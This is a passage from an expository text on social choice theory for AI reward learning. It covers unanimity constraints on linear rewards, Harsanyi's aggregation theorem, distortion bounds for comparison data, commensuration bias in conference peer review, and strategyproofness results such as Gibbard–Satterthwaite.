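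A positive total can arise because the developer set $\eta$ too high, so it doesn't prove that linear rewards are inadequate. Nasipuri and colleagues give an exact test. No weights satisfy every pair in $\mathcal{P}$ if and only if some of the pairs' difference vectors, multiplied by positive numbers, add up to zero. The difference vectors for M's four victories meet this condition, since their sum, four times M's features minus those of A, B, C and D, is zero.

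The corrections are seriously limited because they exist only for options in the training data. Only the weights carry over to new responses. In the example, the weights alone rank D first, A second and M third, which violates the same unanimous preference that the ranking violated before the correction.

### Counting the linear reward's errors

For this reason, Nasipuri and colleagues add a second term to the program, $\lambda\sum_{(a,b)\in\mathcal{P}} u_{ab}$. In its exact form, $u_{ab}$ is 1 if the weights alone fail to put $a$ at least $\eta$ above $b$, and 0 otherwise. Raising $\lambda$ never increases the number of these failures. It can require larger corrections, though never more in total than

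$$\big(\eta+\Delta\sqrt{d}\big)\left\lfloor \frac{m^2}{4}\right\rfloor,$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\Delta$ is the length of the longest difference vector in $\mathcal{P}$. Counting failures exactly is too slow for large datasets, so the practical version charges for the size of each shortfall, $u_{ab} \ge \eta - \langle\theta, x_a-x_b\rangle$ with $u_{ab}\ge 0$, and is again a linear program.

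Making fewer errors does not necessarily reduce violations of unanimity. In the example with five options, the exact version with a large $\lambda$ and a small $\eta$ picks weights that rank D, M, A, B, C. This ranking contradicts only one pair in $\mathcal{P}$, but that pair is M over D, on which the evaluators are unanimous. Keeping M above D would contradict at least two majorities, and the program counts every pair equally. The problem is general because the programs use only the direction of each majority. By Ge and colleagues' impossibility theorem from the previous section, no such rule can guarantee unanimity with a linear output.

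Nasipuri and colleagues compared the uncorrected weights from their programs with a linear Bradley–Terry model. On simulated data with 11 voters, 50 options and 25 features, the second program reversed the fewest pairs, including unanimous ones. They repeated the comparison on the Habermas Machine rankings from the previous section, with 500 questions per trial and $\eta = 0.00001$.

| Number of features | 150 | 200 | 250 | 500 | 768 |
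|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs in $\mathcal{P}$ reversed: second program | 23.5% | 22.1% | 20.6% | 13.3% | 1.4% |
| All pairs in $\mathcal{P}$ reversed: Bradley–Terry | 25.7% | 24.4% | 23.9% | 20.5% | 17.5% |
| Unanimous pairs reversed: second program | 9.3% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| Unanimous pairs reversed: Bradley–Terry | 8.3% | 6.7% | 6.3% | 3.3% | 2.2% |

With all 768 features, violations fall from 17.51% to 1.39%. The headline "16.12% reduction" is therefore in percentage points, and the relative reduction is 92%.

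That figure is a poor guide to what a developer should expect, because 768 weights are enough to fit 500 questions closely and the figure, like those for Bradley–Terry, comes from the rankings used for fitting. With 150 features, the advantage shrinks to about two points. Bradley–Terry also reversed fewer unanimous pairs than the second program at every size from 150 to 500 features. This makes sense, because the Bradley–Terry loss counts a 5–0 pair as five labels on one side, while the program gives it no more weight than a 3–2 pair.

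The corrections may be more useful as a diagnostic. With 768 features, the first program needed a total correction of about 0.0021. If the features had been useless, spacing out four statements for each of 500 questions would have required a total correction of up to 0.02. Relative to that maximum, the features reduced the correction needed by about nine-tenths, though again only on the data used for fitting.

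### Would richer features help?

The falling violation rates in the table suggest that giving the reward model more features is another remedy. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that this has a drawback. They split a reward model's avoidable loss into *embedding loss*, which comes from features that don't distinguish certain responses, and *agreement cost*, which comes from preferences that no single set of scores can match, such as majority cycles.

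In their example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next by two to one. With one yes-or-no feature, two of the responses have the same value, so the model must give them the same reward. A second feature separates all three but reveals the whole cycle. In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues found that adding features lowered embedding loss and raised agreement cost, and that the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

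The split is useful, but it isn't a good reason to withhold features. A reward model can always ignore an extra feature, so adding features never raises the lowest total loss it can reach. In the example with three responses, that lowest total is the same with one feature as with two. If the total loss is lowest at an intermediate number of features, the cause must be imperfect fitting or restrictions on the reward. Agreement cost doesn't prevent unanimity either, because unanimous preferences never form a cycle. The stronger objection to relying on richer features is Hollender and Kraiczy's result that polynomials of any fixed degree can still fail.

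### What a training team could adopt

| Remedy | Result for the five options | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximax Copeland subject to unanimity | A, M, D, B, C | Evaluators' rankings come from linear rewards | No guidance on reward gaps; many linear programs |
| Uniform, equal-length comparisons | A, B and C tied, then M, D | Linear evaluators; control over the data | Can override majorities; missing directions |
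| Individual corrections | M, D, A, B, C | Enough rankings to identify majorities | No corrections for new responses |

All three assume fixed features, so none of the guarantees covers a team that also trains the features.

Rescaling the difference vectors is the easiest change because it keeps the existing loss and labels. A team that trains only a final layer could try it immediately and check whether the model reverses fewer unanimous pairs on held-out data. Leximax Copeland is better suited to a short constitution, where every pair can be judged under each principle and unanimity is easy to verify.

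Ge and colleagues describe the requirement to respect unanimous pairs as a tool that can be added to other rules. A developer could add it to Bradley–Terry training by minimizing the usual loss only over weights that put every unanimous pair in the agreed order. Such weights always exist if the evaluators' preferences are linear. Unlike leximax Copeland, this method would still use the sizes of the majorities to set the reward gaps. It would be just as vulnerable to false unanimity, so a team with a handful of labels per pair should probably penalize violations instead of forbidding them.

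## What changes when evaluators give scores instead of rankings?

A ranking records which of two options an evaluator prefers, while a score can also record by how much. Adding up scores lets a few strong preferences outweigh many weak ones, but a one-point difference may not mean the same strength of preference for every evaluator.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that, under certain assumptions, unanimity forces a group to add up its members' utilities. He considered lotteries whose probabilities everyone agrees on. (Unanimity is a poorer guide when people's beliefs differ, as in Mongin's bridge example.) An evaluator whose preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory has a *utility function* $u_i$ and prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. Harsanyi assumed that the group's preferences satisfy the same axioms,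 and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. **The group's utility function is then a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, plus a constant:**

$$U(x) = c_0 + c_1u_1(x) + \dots + c_nu_n(x).$$

The proof takes three steps.

1. Describe each lottery by the list of expected utilities it gives the evaluators. If two lotteries have the same list, every evaluator is indifferent between them, so the group is too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the list.
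2. Toss a coin to decide between two lotteries. The list for this combined lottery is the average of the two lists, and the group's utility for it is the average of its utilities for the two. The same holds for weighted averages if the coin is biased.
3. Only a weighted sum plus a constant respects averages in this way for every pair of lists and every coin.

Pairwise unanimity leads to the same formula if, for at least one pair of lotteries, all the evaluators strictly prefer the same one. It also guarantees that the weights can be chosen so that none are negative and at least one is positive.

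The theorem excludes some attractive rules, such as choosing whatever is best for the worst-off evaluator. Critics have therefore questioned whether a group should maximize expected utility. The economist Peter Diamond pointed out that a group that does so can't value a fair procedure for its own sake. Suppose two evaluators want opposite things, and the group considers the two outcomes equally good. The group must then be indifferent between always siding with evaluator 1 and tossing a coin, although the coin toss seems fairer.

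### Equal weights need a common scale

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open. Anonymity seems to settle them, since unequal weights would treat some evaluators as more important than others. But a utility function has no natural unit. Consider two evaluators and three options:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Evaluator 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Sum | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sum with evaluator 2's numbers doubled | 12 | 14 | 0 |

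Doubling evaluator 2's numbers changes the winner from A to B, even though evaluator 2's preferences stay the same. They still rank the options B, A, C, and are still indifferent between A for certain and a 20% chance of B with an 80% chance of C. Equal weights on the doubled numbers are the same as weights of 1 and 2 on the original ones, and we can't tell from the two evaluators' preferences which version treats them equally.

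A developer could add up whatever numbers the evaluators submit. This is anonymous, but it gives more influence to evaluators who use larger numbers. Limiting scores to between 1 and 10 reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. An evaluator who uses the whole range can put two options nine points apart, while one who only gives scores from 5 to 7 can put them at most two points apart.

### Do utilities measure welfare?

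Harsanyi saw his theorem as support for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that the utility functions in the theorem only represent preferences over lotteries. The theorem doesn't show that they measure how well off anyone is.

Suppose we could measure two people's welfare directly, and both are cautious about risk, so each ranks lotteries by the expected square root of their own welfare. Each would then be indifferent between a welfare of 4 for certain and an even chance of 16 or 0.

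| | Person 1's welfare | Person 2's welfare | Total welfare | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Option 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

A group that adds up the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem with equal weights chooses option 2, while a utilitarian would choose option 1. The mathematics isn't in dispute, but a weighted sum of these utilities doesn't necessarily measure total benefit. The utilities also reflect caution about risk, which is different from the size of a benefit, even if the risks people are willing to take are the best evidence of how much they care about something.

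On a scale from 1 to 10, a score of 8 is a utility in Harsanyi's sense only if the evaluator would be indifferent between the answer they scored 8 and a lottery with a 7/9 chance of an answer they score 10 and a 2/9 chance of one they score 1. Rating forms don't usually ask about gambles, so a developer who averages ratings is relying on an untested assumption that they are utilities in this sense.

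### Giving everyone the same range

Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens proposed a way to fix the scale in 1999. Under their rule, *relative utilitarianism*, each evaluator's worst option counts as 0 and their best as 1, and the group adds up the results:

$$\hat u_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x) - \min_y u_i(y)}{\max_y u_i(y) - \min_y u_i(y)}.$$

In the example, evaluator 1's utilities for A, B and C become 1, 0.4 and 0, and evaluator 2's become 0.2, 1 and 0. B beats A by 1.4 to 1.2, and doubling evaluator 2's original numbers no longer affects the result. Dhillon and Mertens derived the rule from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions, together with anonymity.

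The result now depends on which options are available. Suppose someone adds an option D, which evaluator 1 scores at 0 and evaluator 2 at 10 on their original scales. Evaluator 2's utilities for A and B shrink to 0.1 and 0.5, so the totals become 1.1 for A, 1.0 for D and 0.9 for B. Adding D has reversed the order of A and B, although both evaluators' original scores for A and B are unchanged. Dhillon and Mertens require only that the result not depend on redundant options. An option is redundant if some lottery over the other options gives every evaluator the same utility. D isn't redundant, because no lottery over A, B and C is worth 10 to evaluator 2.

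The rule also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. An evaluator who barely cares which answer the system gives gets the same range as one whose job depends on the answer. This naturally extends "one person, one vote" to scores, but a developer who wanted scores to give strong preferences more weight would lose part of that benefit.

### What comparisons leave out

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, which contain no scores at all. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility this can cost. They assume that each evaluator has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own, preferring $x$ to $y$ with probability

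$$\sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(x) - u_i(y))\big).$$

The number $\eta$ measures how reliably choices follow utilities. A rule's *distortion* is the highest possible ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the rule achieves, given unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means the rule always achieves at least half of the best achievable average utility.

If each evaluator makes only one comparison and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

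$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

| $\eta$ | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | 73% | 88% | 99.3% | 99.995% |
| Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | 1.08 | 1.31 | 2.53 | 5.00 |
| Upper bound for Borda | 1.17 | 1.72 | 6.42 | 25.0 |

The proof uses a minority with one strong preference and a majority with mild ones. Suppose $\eta = 5$ and a fifth of evaluators value option A at 1 and every other option at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other option at about 0.1. A's average utility is 0.2, and every other option's is about 0.08. But A wins exactly half its comparisons, because the minority chooses it 99% of the time and the majority about 38% of the time. The other options also tie with one another, so every comparison is equivalent to a fair coin toss, and no rule can identify A from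 the results.

The information disappears because choice probabilities level off as utility gaps grow. The minority's utility gap is ten times as large as the majority's, but it moves the probability only about four times as far from one half. More labels of the same kind don't help, since the bound already assumes unlimited data.

Maximal lotteries achieve exactly the lowest possible distortion. Borda's distortion is higher, and for large $\eta$ it is at least about $\eta$, roughly twice the minimum. This is a reason to prefer maximal lotteries that doesn't depend on the consistency axioms discussed earlier.

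The gap widens when further training has to keep the language model close to its original behavior. Let $\eta = 10$, and suppose that one evaluator in a thousand values B at 1 and both A and C at 0, while everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. If the developer draws C for comparisons 2,000 times as often as A or B, the reward model scores B above A, because B beats C slightly more often than A does. This does no harm if the language model can answer with C. But if the original model almost never produces C, training mostly shifts probability between A and B, and it favors B, whose average utility is about a hundredth of A's.

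Gölz and colleagues prove that this loss can grow exponentially with $\eta$, and that it can be unlimited if developers don't draw the two responses in a comparison independently. Nash learning keeps the bound $D(\eta)$ in both cases, because its policy must at least tie in comparisons with every policy close enough to the original model, including the one with the highest average utility. The exponential example requires the compared responses to be very unlike the original model's output. How badly reward-model training can do when they match is an open question.

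All these bounds assume the common scale that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't provide. They also use a single $\eta$ for everyone, so consistent choices count as a sign of strong preferences. An evaluator who cares only a little about politeness but always picks the politer answer looks the same as one who cares a great deal.

### When majorities agree with the average

Distortion describes the worst case, but the option with lower average utility can also win in much simpler cases. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, consider two options. The first is worth 0 to everyone, and the second is worth 1 to 70% of evaluators and −3 to the other 30%. The second option's average utility is −0.2, but it wins about 53% of comparisons, so standard training gives it the higher reward. If the minority's loss grows from 3 to 10, the average falls to −2.3, but the option still wins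 51% of comparisons.

Standard training gives less weight to evaluators with strong preferences. Aouad and colleagues show that when rewards are linear and feature differences are normally distributed, the fitted feature weights point in the same direction as a weighted average of the evaluators' own feature weights. Each evaluator's share of that average is proportional to how uncertain their choices are on average, so someone who nearly always knows which answer they want has almost no influence.

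One proposed remedy is to choose the reward function that contradicts the fewest labels, which is also the objective of Kemeny's rule. This ranks options by average utility if evaluators' utilities are symmetric around the average, meaning that for every group that likes an option more than average, an equally large group likes it less than average by the same amount. A majority then prefers the option with the higher average in every pair. In simulations with artificial personas based on real users, where symmetry wasn't guaranteed, the method disagreed with the population's average preferences on 8% of comparisons, compared with 12% for standard training.

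The symmetry assumption fails when a minority has much more at stake than everyone else, as in the example with the 70% majority. The method then still follows the majority, which is the same mistake standard training makes. It estimates average utility better than standard training in ordinary cases, but it doesn't protect a minority that stands to lose a lot.

Collecting more information from each person may be more promising. Halpern and colleagues describe results for linear rewards showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per evaluator are enough to identify the kinds of evaluators and how common each kind is. The time someone takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel. The developer can also ask for numerical scores directly, as conferences do with reviewers.

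### One map from criteria to overall scores

Reviewers who weigh criteria differently can turn the same criteria scores into different overall scores. The philosopher Carole Lee calls this inconsistency *commensuration bias*.

The organizers of AAAI 2013, an artificial-intelligence conference, tried to prevent it by telling reviewers how to turn scores on eight criteria into an overall score. Reviewers were supposed to give a "strong accept" to any paper that scored 5 or 6 out of 6 on at least one criterion and 1 on none. Taken literally, the rule required a strong accept for a clearly written paper with no substantive contribution, and many reviewers ignored the rule.

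Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, learn the map from the reviews instead. Let $x_{ia}$ be the list of criteria scores that reviewer $i$ gives paper $a$, and $y_{ia}$ the overall score. They assume that each reviewer's own map is *monotone*, meaning that a paper with scores at least as high on every criterion never gets a lower overall score. They then look for the single monotone map $f$ that minimizes

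$$\Bigg\{\sum_{i}\bigg[\sum_{a}\big|y_{ia}-f(x_{ia})\big|^p\bigg]^{q/p}\Bigg\}^{1/q}.$$

The inner sum runs over the papers that reviewer $i$ read. The number $p$ determines how to combine one reviewer's errors on different papers, and $q$ determines how to combine the totals for different reviewers. Both are at least 1 and may be infinite, in which case only the largest error or total counts. If several maps fit equally well, the method picks the one with the smallest sum of squared outputs. Applying $f$ to each review's criteria scores then gives new overall scores based on a common standard.

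Nobody knows the correct map, so no accuracy test can select $p$ and $q$. Noothigattu and colleagues use three axioms instead. They state the axioms for a simplified case in which every reviewer reads every paper and all reviewers agree on the criteria scores, so they differ only in their overall scores.

- *Consensus*: if all reviewers give a paper the same overall score, the map gives it that score.
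- *Efficiency*: sort each paper's overall scores from highest to lowest. If every score in paper A's list is at least as high as the corresponding score in paper B's, the map scores A at least as high as B.
- *Strategyproofness*: no reviewer can bring the map's scores closer to their own by misreporting.

**Only $p = q = 1$ satisfies all three.** Each other choice fails in a small example:

| Choice | Axiom it violates | Reviewers' scores | Result |
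|---|---|---|---|
| $q > 1$ | Strategyproofness | One paper: 1 and 0 | 0.5, but 1 if the reviewer who gave 1 claims 2 |
| $q = 1$, $p$ between 1 and infinity | Efficiency | Paper A: 2, 0, 0; paper B: 0, 1, 0 | For $p = 2$, A gets 0.25 and B gets 0.30 |
| $q = 1$, $p$ infinite | Consensus | Paper A: 0, 2; paper B: 1, 1 | B gets 0.5 |

Efficiency fails even though A's sorted scores (2, 0, 0) are at least as high as B's (1, 0, 0) in every place. With $p = 2$ and $q = 1$, the loss is the sum of the distances from the pair of outputs to each reviewer's pair of scores. Each reviewer in effect pulls the outputs toward their own scores with the same force, however far away those scores are. If reviewer 1 had given A a score of 1, both papers would get 0.21. Raising that score to 2 leaves reviewer 1's pull equally strong, but more of it goes toward raising A's score and less toward lowering B's. As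 a result, B's score rises more than A's.

### Why the answer is a median

When $p = q = 1$, the loss is the sum of the absolute errors, so in the simplified case we can choose each paper's score separately. Suppose five reviewers give a paper 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9. Moving the output from 5 to 6 adds one point of error for each of the three reviewers at 5 or below and removes one point for each of the two above, so the total error rises by one. Moving it from 5 to 4 also raises the total by one. The best output is therefore the median, 5. With an even number of reviewers, every value between the middle two scores gives the same loss, and the tie-breaking rule picks the lower of the two scores.

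Taking medians keeps the map monotone. If one paper's criteria scores are all at least as high as another's, every reviewer gives it at least as high an overall score, so its median is at least as high too. All three axioms then follow from simple properties of medians. For example, if a reviewer's score is below the median, misreporting it can only leave the median unchanged or move it further from the reviewer's true score.

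The median ignores much of the information in the scores. *No Agreement Without Loss* (Barceló, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) compares a paper with scores of 8, 8, 3 and 8 to one with 8, 8, 9 and 8. Both have a median of 8, even though three reviewers score the papers equally and the fourth scores the second paper six points higher. The median therefore violates strong Pareto, but it satisfies pairwise unanimity in the simplified case, because raising every reviewer's score always raises the median.

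Barceló and colleagues propose a stricter axiom, *consistency*. It keeps efficiency and also requires a paper to score strictly higher than another if its sorted scores are at least as high in every place and higher in at least one. Any method with $p = q > 1$ satisfies it in the simplified case. For $p = q = 2$ the output is the mean, so the two papers get 6.75 and 8.25. But Barceló and colleagues prove that no continuous method can satisfy consensus, consistency and strategyproofness together. A conference therefore has to decide whether preventing exaggeration matters more than counting every honest reviewer's scores.

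### Efficiency compares different people's scores

Efficiency demands more than unanimity. Consider two reviewers and two papers:

| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Reviewer 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Sorted scores | 8, 5 | 7, 4 |

Reviewer 2 prefers B, so unanimity doesn't apply. Efficiency still requires the map to score A at least as high as B, because the axiom combines anonymity with dominance. If it doesn't matter who gave which score, we can compare reviewer 1's score for A with reviewer 2's score for B (8 against 7), and reviewer 2's score for A with reviewer 1's score for B (5 against 4). A is higher in both comparisons.

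This works only if an 8 from reviewer 1 means at least as much as a 7 from reviewer 2. Suppose reviewer 2 is a harsh marker, and adding three points to each of reviewer 2's scores would correct for it. The scores become 8 and 8 for A, and 4 and 10 for B, so neither paper dominates the other, even though each reviewer's preferences are the same as before. Reviewers who use the same form can still mean different things by the same number. Barceló and colleagues cite a study of radiology reviewers in which some consistently gave low scores ("assassins") and others consistently gave high ones ("zealots").

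### The test on IJCAI 2017

Noothigattu and colleagues applied the method with $p = q = 1$ to data from IJCAI 2017, another artificial-intelligence conference. The data contained 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers by 1,725 reviewers, who scored papers from 1 to 10 on five criteria and overall. The fitted map differed from a typical reviewer's overall scores by an average of 0.47 points. The researchers gave each paper the median of its new scores and "accepted" 649 papers, as many as the conference had. The two lists overlapped by 79.2%, so about 135 of the conference's accepted papers would have lost their places.

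They find the amount of change reassuring because it is substantial but not drastic, and they believe the new list is better because it reflects the community's opinion. The experiment doesn't test that belief, and it doesn't show that commensuration bias caused all the differences. Discussions among reviewers can also affect a conference's decisions, and taking a median instead of an average changes some results too.

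With $p = q = 1$, the method pools all the reviews and ignores who wrote them, a consequence of the axioms that Noothigattu and colleagues find interesting. As with pooled labels, people who submit more have more influence. At IJCAI, 628 reviewers wrote seven reviews and 238 wrote only one. The axioms apply only where everyone reads every paper, and in that case pooling reviews is equivalent to giving each reviewer one vote. Dividing each reviewer's errors by the number of papers they read would satisfy the axioms equally well, so the theorem is no reason to prefer pooling when workloads differ.

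### When reviewers disagree about the criteria

At a real conference, reviewers also disagree about how novel or sound a paper is. The method still works in the sense that it returns scores, but Barceló and colleagues show that all three axioms fail as originally stated, whatever finite values $p$ and $q$ have. One of their constructions uses two reviewers and a single criterion. With numbers filled in, and $p = q = 1$, it looks like this:

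| Review | Criterion score | Overall score | Score from the fitted map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1, paper A | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Reviewer 1, paper B | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Reviewer 2, paper A | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Reviewer 2, paper B | 4 | 7 | 7 |

Reviewer 1 turns a 2 into a 7, while reviewer 2 turns a 3 into a 5. No monotone map can match both, so it has to give 2 and 3 the same output. Anything from 5 to 7 fits equally well, and the tie-breaking rule picks 5. Paper B's new scores are then 5 and 7, and their lower median is 5. Both reviewers gave B a 7, so consensus fails. Pairwise unanimity fails as well, because A also gets 5, although both reviewers scored B two points higher. (Using the ordinary median would give B a 6, which still isn't 7.)

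Reviewer 2 can get the scores they want by lying about A. If they claim that A deserves a 7, a monotone map fits all four reviews, and the final scores are 5 for A and 7 for B, which match reviewer 2's true opinions.

Barceló and colleagues restore two of the axioms by weakening them. Consensus holds if the reviewers agree on a paper's criteria scores as well as its overall score. Efficiency holds if one paper's reviews can be paired with another's so that, in every pair, the first paper's criteria scores and overall score are all at least as high. Both conditions are reasonable, but reviewers will rarely agree on every criterion, so the weaker consensus axiom offers little protection in practice. Strategyproofness can't be restored this way.

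The method is also discontinuous. Suppose three reviewers read papers A and B. Reviewer 1 scores them 1 and 2.9 on the criterion, reviewer 2 scores them 3 and 1, and reviewer 3 scores them 3 and 4. Reviewers 1 and 3 give B an overall score of 7, and every other overall score is 5. Reviewer 1's 7 for a criterion score of 2.9 conflicts with the two 5s for a criterion score of 3. The map therefore lowers the 7 to 5, and B's median is 5. If reviewer 1 had given B 3.1 on the criterion, there would be no conflict and B's median would be 7. The same jump occurs with whole-number scores when reviewer 1's criterion score for B moves from 3 to 4.

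To fix this, Barceló and colleagues suggest fitting a separate linear map with nonnegative weights to each reviewer's scores. The conference then combines these maps into one, combines the reviewers' criteria scores for each paper in the same way, and applies the combined map to the combined scores. For $p$ and $q$ above 1, small changes in the criteria scores now cause only small changes in the result. A version of consistency also holds if every criterion matters to at least one reviewer.

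The linear repair doesn't satisfy even the weaker form of consensus, because a straight-line fit can't match every score exactly, and it still isn't strategyproof. It also needs more data than most conferences have. With five criteria and a constant, each reviewer's map has six unknowns, and about 40% of the IJCAI reviewers wrote fewer than six reviews. Noothigattu and colleagues had rejected separate maps for this reason. Barceló and colleagues present the linear method only as a proof of concept.

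### Accuracy instead of axioms

Kitch and Shah set the axioms aside and try to predict overall scores as accurately as possible. (Shah is also one of the researchers behind the axiomatic method.) They argue that the axioms may be unnecessary when the main purpose is a reliable estimate, and that simply minimizing a loss over all monotone maps can fit the noise in small datasets. Their method therefore adds a penalty for departing from a linear map. For $N$ reviews with criteria scores $x_j$ and overall scores $y_j$, it minimizes

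$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\big(f(x)-g(x)\big)^2$$

over monotone maps $f$ and linear monotone maps $g$, where $X$ is the set of criteria scores in the data. If $\lambda$ is 0, any monotone map will do, and if it is infinite, the map must be linear. The method tries several values and keeps the one that best predicts reviews it wasn't fitted to. Kitch and Shah prove that its error vanishes as the number of reviews grows, whatever the true monotone map is, as long as every combination of criteria scores can occur. If the true map is linear, the method does nearly as well as linear regression.

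They applied it to the 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026, where reviewers score three criteria from 1 to 4 and the paper as a whole from 0 to 10 in steps of 2. The best value of $\lambda$ was 0, and the linear map made the worst predictions. An extra point on one criterion was worth about 0.4 points overall when the other two scores were 1 or 2, and about 1.2 points when they were 3 or 4. Contribution accounted for 47% of the criteria's predictive power, more than soundness or presentation.

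The data favored a flexible map, which is unsurprising because there are only 64 possible combinations of criteria scores and the conference had nearly 1,200 reviews per combination on average. With $\lambda = 0$, the loss is the same as the axiomatic method's loss with $p = q = 2$, so the two approaches differ less than their justifications suggest. In the simplified case, Kitch and Shah's fit gives the mean, while the axiomatic method gives the median. Their fit satisfies consensus and consistency in that case and fails only strategyproofness.

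They estimate that nearly 16% of decisions, covering roughly 3,000 submissions, would change without commensuration bias. Kitch and Shah model the conference as accepting the papers with the highest average overall scores until it reaches the actual acceptance rate of 29%. Under this model, about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer per paper moved their score by a single step. The 16% may therefore reflect how many papers are close to the cutoff as much as how differently reviewers weigh the criteria. The model leaves out the judgment of the area chairs who oversee the reviews.

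Reviewers' departures from the common map may not be errors. In Kitch and Shah's model, each overall score is the common map's output plus random noise, and the noise includes differences of opinion. A reviewer who gives unusual weight to soundness may be careless, or may work in a field where one flawed step makes a proof worthless. In the second case, replacing the reviewer's score would impose the majority's standards on a smaller field. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest learning separate maps for different research communities, but a person or an algorithm then has to draw the boundaries between communities.

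Conferences have so far used these maps more cautiously. The organizers of AAAI 2022 used the axiomatic method to identify reviews with large commensuration bias. Kitch and Shah report that program chairs have alerted area chairs to such reviews so that the area chairs can monitor them more closely. An area chair can read the review and find out whether the reviewer had a good reason for the score.

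## What happens when evaluators misreport?

Anonymity and unanimity constrain how a rule treats the judgments evaluators report, which may differ from their actual judgments. A rule is *strategyproof* if no evaluator can get an outcome they like better by misreporting. For a rule $f$ that names one winner, suppose profile $P$ contains evaluator $i$'s honest ranking, and $P'$ is the same profile with a different ranking from $i$. Strategyproofness requires that evaluator $i$ never prefer $f(P')$ to $f(P)$.

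### A profitable lie under Borda

In the opening example, three evaluators rank A > B > C and two rank B > C > A, so B wins under Borda. The three can make A win by reporting A > C > B instead.

| Ballots | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| The three report A, C, B | 6 | 4 | 5 | A |
| The two also report C, B, A | 6 | 2 | 7 | C |

One liar is enough to tie A with B, and A then wins if ties go to A. If the evaluators label pairs, the three lie only when they compare B with C, and their labels still form a consistent ranking. When every pair is equally common, reward-model training ranks the options as Borda does, so the same lie gives A the highest reward.

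In the last row, the two other evaluators retaliate by promoting C, which they prefer to A. C then wins, although all five evaluators prefer B to C. Borda satisfies unanimity here only for the reported rankings, all of which put C above B.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem. The philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson conjectured this in 1961, and Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1973 and 1975. Their theorem concerns rules that name one winner for every profile of strict rankings. **If at least three options can win, only a dictatorship is strategyproof.**

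A rule is strategyproof if no evaluator can ever gain by misreporting. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof rule that names one winner must have a dictator if at least three options can win. Under unanimity every option can win, because everyone might rank it first, and an anonymous rule with two or more evaluators can't have a dictator. So with three or more options, no anonymous and unanimous rule that names one winner is strategyproof. Breaking ties alphabetically doesn't help, because the theorem doesn't require the rule to treat the options alike.

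With two evaluators and three options, anonymity allows a short proof. Suppose a rule has all three properties. Let $x$ and $y$ be any two options, and $z$ the third.

1. Let one evaluator rank $x, y, z$ and the other $y, x, z$. By unanimity $z$ doesn't win. Suppose $x$ does. (If $y$ wins, exchange the names.)
2. Let the second evaluator report $y, z, x$ instead. This can't make $y$ win, or they would have lied in step 1. Unanimity still rules out $z$, so $x$ wins.
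3. Let the first evaluator report $x, z, y$. Again $x$ wins, because otherwise someone with that ranking would report $x, y, z$.
4. The second evaluator now gets their last choice. If any other report changed the winner, they would use it, so $x$ wins whatever they report.
5. An evaluator who ranks $x, y, z$ could report $x, z, y$ and be sure of $x$. So $x$ must win whenever the first evaluator ranks it first. By anonymity, the second evaluator has the same power.

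The same argument, applied to the two options other than $x$, shows that one of them also has this property. If one evaluator ranks $x$ first and the other ranks this second option first, both have to win, which is impossible.

The theorem guarantees only that there is some preference profile in which an evaluator can get a result they prefer by misreporting. With two options, majority rule is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can never get you a better result.

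### Random dictatorship

Choosing the outcome by lottery can remove the incentive to misreport. A lottery rule is strategyproof if no evaluator can raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever utilities fit their ranking. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, calls a rule *unilateral* if only one evaluator can affect the outcome, and *duple* if the outcome always comes from a fixed pair of options. He proved that every strategyproof rule is a random mixture of unilateral and duple rules, with fixed probabilities.

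Unanimity rules out most duple and unilateral rules. A duple rule that can only choose A or B violates it when everyone ranks C first. A unilateral rule that sometimes picks its evaluator's second choice violates it when all evaluators submit the same ranking. Only random dictatorship remains. It draws one evaluator at random and chooses their favorite, and anonymity requires each evaluator to have the same $1/n$ chance of being drawn. Evaluators can't gain by misreporting, because a ballot matters only when it is drawn, and then the rule chooses whatever its owner ranked first.

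*The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance* (Barbera, 1977) shows that a voting rule that limits the role of chance and meets a unanimity condition is still either dictatorial or manipulable.

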